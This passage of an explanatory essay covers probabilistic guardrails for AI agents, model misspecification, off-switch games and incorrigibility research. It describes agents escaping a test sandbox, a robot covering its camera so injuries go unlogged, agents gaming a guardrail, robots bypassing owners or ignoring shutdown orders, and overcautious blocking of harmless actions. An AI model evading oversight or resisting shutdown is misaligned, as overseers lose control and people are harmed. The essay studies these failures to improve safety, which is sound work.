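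The agents escaped in July because the testers' model of the system was incomplete. The testers had treated one component as a way to fetch software packages, but the agents found that it could also send requests to other machines. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the testers' model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

Their argument concerns programs that either break a rule or don't. When the safety claim is a probability, the numbers in the model must also be right, and checking them takes measurements as well as proofs. An engineer could prove that the kitchen robot never lights the stove when its calculated risk is 1 in 2,000 or more, but she would still have to open the cupboard to find out where the sensors are.

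## Bounding the probability of harm with a set of plausible theories

An engineer who hasn't yet opened the cupboard could give the kitchen robot two theories about its gas sensors. If the sensors fail independently, the risk of a leak when both are silent is about 1 in 8,900. If they always give the same reading, it is about 1 in 940. If the robot gives the first theory a probability of 90%, the average risk is about 1 in 4,800, which is below the limit of 1 in 2,000, so the robot lights the stove. If it used only the second theory, it would call the owner.

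In February 2024, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that an AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action will cause major harm. Later that year, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The theorems concern a guardrail, a component that blocks a proposed action when the action's estimated probability of harm is too high.

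The guardrail assesses each action just before the agent takes it. Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests done beforehand are only spot checks. A dangerous AI can pass them because the test conditions differ from real use, or because it recognises that it is being tested.

### From an average to a worst case

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. The committee cannot underestimate the danger if it adopts the highest estimate any member gives, because the correct member's estimate is at most that high.

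In practice, some theories fit the evidence better than others. Suppose three remain, with these posteriors and these probabilities that a proposed action will cause harm:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The products add up to 0.0087, which is the average probability of harm. A guardrail that used this average with a limit of 1% would allow the action, even though it would probably cause harm if C were true. A guardrail that used the highest probability given by any theory, 0.6, would block it. But a large enough collection of theories will always include an absurd one that predicts disaster, so this guardrail also needs a rule for deciding which theories are credible.

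### Independent data

In the easier case, every observation is an independent draw from the same source, such as inspections of randomly chosen valves. Bengio and colleagues assume that the theories can be listed one after another, that no two make identical predictions, and that the true one has a prior probability above zero. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it is always the most probable theory.

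The guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. In the table that is C, so the bound is 0.6. The bound holds if the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, but its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as large as the true theory's.

The argument fails if the true theory doesn't yet have the highest posterior. Suppose C is true, but misleading early observations have cut its posterior to 0.001 and raised A's to 0.909. B now has the largest product, so the guardrail reports a risk of 0.02 when the real risk is 0.6.

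The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, which can vary widely. Suppose a valve sticks in 60% of trials, and a rival theory predicts 50%. If the true theory starts out 1,000 times less probable than its rival, it should become equally probable after about 340 trials. If the true rate is 51%, this should take about 35,000 trials. An engineer who doesn't know which theory is true can't tell whether she has run enough trials.

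### Data that depend on the past

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The posterior of the true theory therefore may not approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below the theory's prior. The proof, like the one about the trolley near the stairs, uses a score that never rises on average. Here the score is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory.

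Suppose the true theory predicts that a warning light will come on half the time, and its only rival predicts 90% of the time. The true theory has a posterior of 1/4, so the score is 4. If the light comes on, the posterior falls to 0.156 and the score rises to 6.4. If it stays off, the posterior rises to 0.625 and the score falls to 1.6. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average score is still 4.

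This is true in general because Bayes' rule multiplies the score by

(probability of the observation, averaged over all theories) / (its probability under the true theory)

To find the average change, we weight the change for each possible observation by that observation's true probability, which cancels the denominator. This leaves the sum of the theories' combined forecast over all possible observations, which can't exceed 1. The calculation doesn't require the observations to be independent.

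Like the trolley's score, this one is unlikely to climb far. It has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. There is therefore at most a 5% chance that the posterior of the true theory will ever fall below a twentieth of its prior. More generally, for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(posterior of the true theory ever falls below δ × its prior) ≤ δ

Bengio and colleagues show that this can't be improved much without further assumptions. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5%, its rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory starts with a small prior, the first observation reduces its probability to about a twentieth of that prior, and later evidence can't restore it because both theories predict that evidence equally well.

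The guardrail can now define a credible set. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. For A, the share is 0.90/0.90, or 1. For B it is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09, and for C it is 0.01/1, or 0.01. The bound is the highest probability of harm in the set:

| α | Credible set | Bound on the probability of harm |
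| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | A, B and C | 0.6 |

By the main theorem, if α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the bound holds at every moment and for every action with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the true theory's posterior will probably never fall below δ times its prior, and so never below α. Since the posteriors never add up to more than 1, any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. When the set includes the true theory, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least as high as the true probability.

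If the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. Both values in the table are far above that. For 95% confidence with α at 0.05, the prior would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. With α at 0.005, it would have to exceed 0.1.

A very small α also makes the set large. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.5 and α is 0.00005, the set could contain almost 14,000 theories, and the guardrail would have to find the most alarming one before each action. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that doesn't need a credible set. The bound is the largest product divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example, it is 0.006/0.00005, or 120, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

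### Setting α without knowing the truth

To choose α, the designer needs to know the prior of the true theory, but she doesn't know which theory is true. In his February post, Bengio suggests a prior that favours short theories, for example by halving the probability for every extra bit of description. If the true theory took 1,000 bits to write down, about two lines of text, its prior would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be about 20 times smaller than that for 95% confidence.

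The credible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The paper's authors acknowledge that they can offer no general guidance on estimating this prior, but they suggest training the system first and using the posteriors at the end of training as the new priors. The true theory will usually have gained a lot of probability by then, but the designer still has to guess how much.

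Statisticians have a version that avoids the guess. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) keeps a theory if its posterior is more than δ times its own prior. By the same argument about the score, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory never leaves the set, however small its prior. Suppose δ is 0.05 and theory C now has a posterior of 0.01. If its prior was 0.1, it stays in the set and the bound is 0.6. If its prior was 0.4, the same posterior is too low, so C is removed and the bound drops to 0.02.

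A theory's posterior divided by its prior equals the probability it gave to the data divided by the marginal likelihood of the whole collection. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes sets of this kind and notes that the logarithm of the marginal likelihood determines their size. With δ at 0.05, the method drops a theory only if the probability it gave to the data was at most one-twentieth of the collection's average.

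Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate their method with an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 of them green. In one run, after 61 draws, they could conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green. A bad prior only makes the confidence set wider. The true number of green balls is certain to be among the candidates, because it must be between 0 and 1,000.

A wider set is a bigger problem for a guardrail. For example, the set could include a theory in which the world works exactly as it really does until next Tuesday, when every action becomes fatal. This theory has fit all the data as well as the true theory, so this method never drops it, no matter how tiny its prior. A guardrail that uses α can exclude this theory, but only by assuming that the true theory isn't equally improbable.

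### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see each arm's ten features, which are either on or off. A hidden list determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features that are on. There are only 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

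The agent tends to choose arms that it expects to pay well, but the machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a fixed threshold. The most attractive arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, each with several limits on the probability of an explosion:

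| Guardrail | Probability of harm it uses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True theory | The real one, which no practical guardrail could know | Almost no deaths with strict limits, many with a limit of 10% |
| Average | The average over all theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths with strict limits, frequent deaths with looser ones, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Credible set | The highest in the set | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, many deaths when α is near 1 |
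| Rule for independent data | That of the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the credible set with a small α |

Even an agent that knows the risk perfectly isn't protected if the limit on risk is too loose. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. The theorems limit the risk of each action, so limiting the risk over a whole day or year requires a much stricter limit for each action.

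With intermediate values of α, the credible set performed about as well as the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes with the reverse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the more complicated method is better in practice. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives 95% confidence only when α is below about 0.00005, and no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. An α small enough for a meaningful guarantee makes the guardrail so restrictive that the agent can do very little.

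In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, so that the researchers could compare the bound with the true risk. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. Among actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

An overall success rate can easily hide this. Suppose a guardrail assesses 90 fairly safe actions and 10 dangerous ones, and its bound holds for all the safe ones but only two of the dangerous ones. The bound then holds 92% of the time, even though the guardrail has underestimated the risk of eight of the ten dangerous actions. Outside testers should therefore ask for separate results for dangerous actions.

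### The cost of caution

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, the first of which is how to keep a guardrail from greatly overestimating harm. More data may not help. Suppose a credible theory predicts that opening a harmless valve will cause an explosion. The guardrail blocks the agent from opening the valve, so the agent never makes the observation that would refute the theory.

One solution is to have a person demonstrate that the action is safe. Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner uses this idea. It predicts what a human demonstrator would do, and takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any theory in its credible set assigns to it. When the theories' predictions differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

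They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner had about half a million theories of how the agent chooses, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the theories had equal priors, the true one had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of ever leaving the set.

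This result is much better than the one in the slot machine experiment, partly because asking for help gave the learner safe evidence. But the result doesn't follow from the theorem. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step. With these numbers the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum would be only 32,768 even for a learner that asked at every step. They call the limit's steep dependence on the prior a weakness.

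A discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post announcing the paper, considered how many times the learner might have to ask for help. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable theories, and each of the 999 false ones is wrong about a different decision. At every decision, one theory that has been right so far disagrees with the rest, so the learner has to ask for help about 1,000 times to rule out all the false theories. One commenter used a similar case to argue that the number of requests grows in proportion to 1 divided by the prior probability of the true theory. The commenter thought this prior was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, in which case no human could answer all the requests.

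One of the paper's authors agreed with the conclusion but thought the case was preposterous in the real world. Most false theories would make mistakes early, so a few observations would eliminate huge numbers of them. After that, the number of requests would depend on how probable the truth was compared with "treacherous" theories, which predict well until an error would do the most damage. This is a good reason to expect fewer requests, but nobody in the discussion could estimate the ratio of those two probabilities, and the first commenter had already warned that a bad ratio would make the whole approach fail.

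### When the record of harm is wrong

A guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot learns about injuries from a log based on camera footage. One theory predicts that the log will show an injury whenever somebody is hurt. Another predicts that it will show one whenever the camera records somebody being hurt. As long as the camera works, the two theories make the same predictions, so even many years of perfect records would leave their relative probability at its prior value.

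Suppose the robot covers the camera and then injures someone, and the log shows nothing. If the empty log had a probability of 1% under the first theory and 100% under the second, the first becomes 100 times less probable relative to the second. The guardrail may then drop the theory about real injuries and keep the one about recorded injuries, under which covering the camera makes the robot look safe.

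Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. If α is small enough, both theories will very probably remain in the credible set until the first failure. If the theory about real injuries also treats tampering with the camera as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But somebody must have included such a theory and given it a reasonable prior, because the data can't supply it. This answer also doesn't help if the camera breaks by accident.

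### Which assumptions an outsider can check

The proofs are short, and any mathematician can check them. A reader can also check that the theories can be listed one after another. Any collection of computer programs can be listed this way, but not a collection that allows every number between 0 and 1 as the chance that a valve sticks. In such a continuous collection, each exact value can have a prior of zero, and the theorem no longer applies.

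Inspection cannot confirm that the true theory is in the collection, and if it isn't, the guarantee no longer holds. But the guardrail's record can show that something is wrong. Suppose it allows 1,000 actions, each with a bound of at most 1%, and 30 of them cause harm. If the bounds were correct, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. Either this is one of the rare histories that δ allows for, or an assumption is false. This check works for harms like dropped parcels and small fires, but not for catastrophes, where even one failure is too many.

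The theorems also require harm to be a defined event that either happens or doesn't. Developers need a source of data about harm, though not a formal rule defining it, and Bengio and colleagues leave finding that source to future work. They also leave open how to turn an instruction in ordinary language into such an event, but suggest treating different readings of the instruction as different theories. If it is unclear whether a bruise counts as an injury, the guardrail would use the strictest credible reading. Outsiders could test this by checking which borderline cases the guardrail blocks.

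Three further open problems concern computation. A real guardrail would have far more than 1,024 theories, so it would have to estimate the posteriors, probably with a neural network. It would also need a fast way to find the credible theory that assigns the highest probability to harm. A complete theory of the world is too large to handle, so the guardrail might have to work with partial ones, much as people do when they imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong.

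Bengio emphasises that better estimates of the posterior require more computing power but not more data, so the approach could become safer as computers improve. His earlier post explains that, in the meantime, overlooking a plausible theory is a worse error than treating an implausible one as plausible, because it may lead the guardrail to approve a disaster with high confidence rather than just be too cautious. Sampling from the network won't reveal the theories it has overlooked, because it almost never produces them. Bengio suggests searching with a second, more exploratory generator and including every theory in the scientific literature, so that the AI would miss only theories that people have missed too. An outsider could test part of this by hiding a known theory from the developers' checks and seeing whether the network finds it.

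The last open problem is how to allow for the errors that remain. Even if these errors are rare, an agent rewarded for getting its actions approved may learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. The outsider would therefore need to test the guardrail against an agent that is trying to get past it, because a test on randomly chosen actions would not measure this risk.

### Other guarantees for guardrails

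Some recent guardrails use a similar worst-case rule. *CIVeX* (2026) checks actions proposed by language agents, such as restarting a service, against several causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what). It allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its benefit is at least zero under every graph. If the true graph is among them and the other assumptions hold, the probability that an action is both harmful and allowed stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

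That figure is a share of all proposed actions, not of those allowed. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the guardrail allows 100, a 5% limit is compatible with an average of 50 harmful actions among those 100. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that 95% of allowed actions are safe.

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones, doesn't need a true theory. It gives each action a risk score and sets a cutoff using examples that people have labelled as safe or harmful. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, it chooses the loosest cutoff that would have allowed no more than nine harmful actions. This guarantees that, on average, at most 1% of new actions will be both allowed and harmful, provided the new cases are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their probabilities.

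Outsiders can check this assumption more easily, by labelling a fresh batch of actions and counting the harmful ones that get through. But the assumption would fail if an agent or an attacker changed its behaviour in response to the safeguard. The method also needs many examples to rule out rare harms. A limit of one in a million requires 999,999 examples, even if none of those it lets through is harmful.

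Bengio's group has since changed its rule. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it abstains. This could reduce overcaution. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying whatever anyone does, an absolute limit of 1% would block every treatment, but a comparison with doing nothing would not. The new guarantee is also relative to the posterior instead of the true theory, so it no longer limits the real probability of harm.

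## What happens when no hypothesis is true

A guardrail that bounds the probability of harm depends on realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those it considers and has a prior probability above zero. If every hypothesis it considers is false, the model is misspecified. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes this as the normal situation, because the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly. In models with finitely many parameters, more data usually reduce the effect of a bad prior but generally can't correct misspecification.

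### Certain and wrong by a factor of five

Suppose a warehouse robot breaks something on 5% of its trips. Its program has only two hypotheses, that the rate is 1% or that it is 20%, and starts by giving them equal probability. Each trip without damage multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, and each trip with damage divides them by 20. In 1,000 trips, about 950 cause no damage and 50 do. The trips without damage add 202.4 to the natural log of the odds and the others subtract 149.8, for a net rise of about 53. The program now puts the odds in favour of 1% at nearly 10²³ to 1.

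We can predict this result from the relative entropy, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts, on average, than the truth does. For a true rate p and a hypothetical rate q, it is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This comes to 0.041 for the 1% hypothesis and 0.094 for the 20% hypothesis. The difference is about 0.053 per trip, or 53 over 1,000 trips.

An inspector could read both hypotheses in the code and confirm that the robot had applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its risk estimate would still be wrong by a factor of five. If its owner lets it travel alone whenever the estimated risk is below 2%, it will go. A guardrail based on a credible set would probably make the same mistake, because the posterior of the 20% hypothesis soon becomes so small that only the 1% hypothesis remains in the set.

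As the robot makes more trips, it approaches certainty in the 1% hypothesis if the true rate is below about 6.6%, and in the 20% hypothesis if the true rate is above that.

### The closest hypothesis may not be safe

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this result. If the observations are independent draws from the same source, the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy. For this to hold, the prior must give enough probability to hypotheses near that one, and the collection of hypotheses must not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough.

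Sometimes the closest hypothesis is good enough. Suppose an engineer wants to learn how a robot's average braking distance depends on its speed, and wrongly assumes that the variation around the average follows a bell curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that she can still learn the right relationship.

But she may be badly wrong about how often the robot overshoots by a long way. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, calculate how large this error can be. The probability of a deviation of at least six standard deviations is about 2 in a billion under a bell curve, but it can be 1 in 36, or 14 million times as high, under another distribution with the same average and standard deviation. Owhadi and colleagues admit that this case is extreme and that a moderate amount of data would reveal it. But disastrous overshoots fall in the tails, and a distribution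 that looks like a bell curve in the middle and has somewhat fatter tails is much harder to detect.

Relative entropy also averages over everything a system predicts, so common and unimportant events can outweigh rare disasters. Suppose a robot predicts whether a door will be open and, independently, whether it will injure someone:

| | Door open | Injury | Relative entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
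| Truth | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006 |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 |

If A and B are the only hypotheses, the robot converges on A because A is right about doors. It then underestimates the risk of injury by a factor of 1,000.

Misspecification can also make a system overconfident even when its estimate is right on average. Suppose a faulty logger records every trip four times, and the program treats the copies as separate trips. Its 95% intervals for the damage rate will be half as wide as they should be and contain the true rate only about 67% of the time. A common repair, which Jewson reviews, is to raise the likelihood to a power w, known as the learning rate. With w = 1/4, each record counts as a quarter of a trip, and the intervals are the right width again. But this repair doesn't help the robot that considers only 1% and 20%.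 After 1,000 trips its log odds are 13 instead of 53, and it is still converging on 1%.

### When Bayes' rule misses even the closest hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can miss the best available hypothesis. They simulated points around a flat line, tossing a coin for each one. On heads, they chose a random position along the line and added noise to the height. On tails, they put the point exactly on the line at position zero. The hypotheses were curves of increasing complexity, all with the false assumption that the noise was the same size everywhere.

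The flat line was one of these hypotheses, had a substantial prior, and would have given the best predictions. Yet after 100 points the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly, and as the data grew, it shifted to increasingly complex models. This can happen because a mixture of wrong curves may give the data a higher probability than any single hypothesis. When Grünwald and van Ommen used only the noisy points, for which the noise assumption was true, ordinary Bayesian inference worked well.

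Their repair, SafeBayes, learns the learning rate from the data. Here the learned rate was about 0.4, and the method predicted well. They caution that more study is needed to find out whether real data cause the same problem.

A single corrupted observation can also move the posterior arbitrarily far from the truth, according to *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026). Suppose a thermometer gives 99 readings of about 20 degrees and then a faulty one of 2,000. A program that assumes bell-shaped errors of about 1 degree, and has no strong prior, will estimate the temperature at 39.8 degrees, give or take 0.1. A model that assumes errors with fatter tails could treat the last reading as a fault.

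Owhadi and colleagues prove that two people with almost identical models can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. In their example, someone wants to estimate the average of an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. She takes one very precise reading, 0.5, and estimates that the average is 0.5. A second person uses the same model, except that readings extremely close to 0.5 are a billion times less likely unless the average is almost 1. After the same reading, he concludes that the average is almost 1.

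Nobody would make that change by accident, because it has to be in exactly the right place for the reading. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in this kind of analysis always depends on the data, and that the instability gets worse with more data and more complex systems. Their result requires continuous quantities measured very precisely. When there are only a few possible outcomes, such as damage or no damage, small errors in the model cause only small errors in the conclusion. The warehouse robot went wrong for a simpler reason, since neither of its hypotheses was close to the truth. But the result means that a developer who measures something continuous can't defend a conclusion just by showing that the model is nearly right.

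### Why a robot might let itself be switched off

We want to be able to stop a robot that has the wrong model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to let people stop it. In their game, a robot has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to its owner. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, giving her the chance to switch it off. Being off has a value of 0 to her.

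Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. If the robot waits for her decision, and she knows what the plan is worth, she will allow it only if it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

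People make mistakes, so they also considered an owner who follows the Boltzmann rule and allows a plan of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/s))

where a larger s means more mistakes. If s is 10, she allows the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.6, which is still better than acting. But if the robot were 99% sure that the plan was good, acting would be worth 9.6 and waiting only 7.2, so it would bypass her. With these numbers, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 91% sure.

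This is sometimes the right choice, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to nursery. But the argument for safety depends on the robot being uncertain when it should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and they leave misspecification to later work. In the warehouse example, a robot with a false model can become nearly certain after 1,000 ordinary trips.

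Even an accurate model doesn't guarantee deference when the robot and its owner know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with code for deleting files. The owner knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

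| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the owner's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average payoff is 7/4. An assistant that cares only about her payoff will therefore sometimes bypass her, even though both are rational.

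### How a wrong model removes the reason to obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer what a person wants from her orders and disobey orders they judge to be mistakes. With the right model, such a robot does better than one that always obeys, because people do give bad orders. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

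Suppose an owner orders a robot to take a slow route because the fast one passes a fragile vase. If the robot's model includes speed but not vases, the order looks like a mistake, and the robot takes the fast route. In the simulations, a robot whose model had extra features instead obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

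*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can leave a robot with no reason to obey. In the paper's example, a safe plan is always worth 1 to the robot's owner. A risky plan is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. The robot doesn't know which case it is in, but it can learn this from the owner's orders. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the reward function, so that the robot calculates 54 instead of −50.

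With the wrong sign, the risky plan appears to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot chooses the risky plan in either case. It can still learn from the owner's orders which case it is in, but this no longer affects its decision, so it will ignore her even if she tells it to shut down.

The error coincides with the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the robot achieved the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the owner would be better off without the robot.

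Carey then supposes that the programmer hard-codes the robot to shut down when ordered. The owner can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, so its average value is 0.9. But the faulty robot has a reason to avoid situations in which the shutdown order works, and if it can avoid them, the average becomes negative again.

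Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a robot without the error will shut down instead of doing its work. If the reward exactly replaces what the robot expects to lose, the robot will accept shutdown when avoiding it would leave the robot slightly worse off, but will avoid it for even a slight gain. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the prior and the reward function were wrong. The robot would also need a reason not to remove or avoid the module, and his examples don't provide one.

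Some later proposals don't rely on the robot being unsure of what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts updates to it, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that provably makes an agent correctable.

### Considering more hypotheses

A warehouse robot that considered every whole percentage from 1 to 99 would converge on 5%. Even a small change to the designer's original list can reveal a problem. If she replaces 1% with 2%, the robot becomes nearly certain of 2% after the same 1,000 trips. The answer shouldn't depend so heavily on her choice after that much data. Sensitivity analysis tests for this kind of dependence, but Jewson says formal versions that vary the model, not just the prior, are rare.

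Adding hypotheses takes more computation, and Carey notes that nobody can reason over all possible worlds and values. It can also make predictions worse. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulation, the flat line would have predicted well if the complex curves had not been included. For robots that take orders, however, Milli and colleagues' results suggest that including too many features is much safer than including too few.

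A designer can also add a hypothesis that means "none of these". Bayes' rule requires every hypothesis to assign probabilities to the data, so she has to decide what this one predicts. For the warehouse robot, she could make every damage rate equally likely under it. If she gives it a prior of one in a million and splits the rest between the 1% and 20% hypotheses, it should become more probable than the 1% hypothesis after about 400 trips, 20 of them with damage. After 1,000 trips, 50 of them with damage, the robot would assign "none of these" a probability close to 1 and estimate the damage rate at 51/1,002, or about 5.1%.

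A tiny amount of prior probability in the right place can completely change the conclusion a system eventually reaches. Owhadi and colleagues prove a general version of this and treat it as a sign of instability. Two priors can look practically identical to an inspector even though only one leads to the truth.

The new hypothesis covers only the kind of error the designer imagined. Suppose the robot crosses a wet patch of floor on 5% of its trips, always breaks something there, and never breaks anything elsewhere. It will correctly learn that its overall damage rate is 5%, but it will also predict a 5% risk on its next trip across the wet patch, when the true risk is 100%.

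### Using a set of probabilities

A designer who doesn't trust any single prior can use a set of them and act on the most worrying answer. Ammann lists such imprecise probabilities among what the Safeguarded AI programme's tools should eventually support.

Using a set of priors wouldn't help the warehouse robot if the only hypotheses were still 1% and 20%. Someone who began by favoring 20% by a million to one would be almost certain of 1% after 1,000 trips, and so would someone who began by favoring 1% just as strongly. Their agreement might reassure an inspector, but it would come from both of them leaving out the true rate.

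The set must therefore include different likelihoods as well as different priors. For example, the first hypothesis could allow any damage rate up to 6%. The robot would then report a risk of up to 6%, and a limit of 2% would keep it off the warehouse floor. But the same limit would also stop a robot whose true damage rate was 1%.

With a richer set, the range of answers can become too wide to be useful. Owhadi and colleagues consider an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 and ask how likely it is to exceed 0.75. They assume almost nothing except its expected average, 0.375. Before any data, the highest probability in the range is 50%. If we know the probability of each very precise reading only to within a factor of 1.1, that maximum rises to 87% after 10 readings and 99% after 25, whatever the readings are. More data widen the range because each reading adds another small uncertainty, and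 the worst case combines them all.

### Checking predictions against events

A predictive check tests whether any of the hypotheses fits what happened, not just which fits best. After 100 trips, five of them with damage, the warehouse robot already gives the 1% hypothesis a posterior probability of about 99.5%. But if the damage rate really were 1%, the chance of damage on five or more of 100 trips would be only 0.3%, and the chance of damage on 50 or more of 1,000 trips would be less than one in a billion billion.

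An engineer who repeats a check after every trip will eventually get a false alarm. She can control this risk by dividing the probability of the data under the "none of these" hypothesis by their probability under the 1% hypothesis. If the true rate is 1%, this ratio, like the score in the guardrail theorem, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 5%, the ratio should reach 20 after about 150 trips.

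By then the robot will have broken something on seven or eight of them. Rarer harms take far longer to detect. If the true risk of a death is 1 in 20,000 and the model puts it at 1 in 100,000, there is a 61% chance that 10,000 trips will pass without a death and the check will find nothing wrong. The check would also miss the wet floor unless somebody thought to count wet and dry trips separately.

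Milli and colleagues designed a check for robots that learn from orders. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records how often its model, given only that order, would have led it to take the same action. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something the person cares about, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

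Carey describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose a robot's model treats two different actions as one, and whenever the robot chooses that combined action, it performs the worse of the two. During the trial period, the person always orders the better one. The model appears to predict her orders perfectly, so the robot passes the check and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every future order to shut down.

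Run-time anomaly detection applies a similar idea to each new observation. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the model gave an observation a probability below 1 in 10,000. If it receives one observation per second, it will raise up to eight or nine false alarms a day even when the model is correct. It can quickly detect a sudden change, such as a broken sensor that reports impossible temperatures. But it would never react to the warehouse robot's accidents, because the model gives each of them a probability of 1% and only their total number is surprising.

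An alarm also helps only if the robot has something safe to do next. A warehouse robot can usually stop and call someone, but a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely do the same.

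## The safety argument for an AI that only predicts

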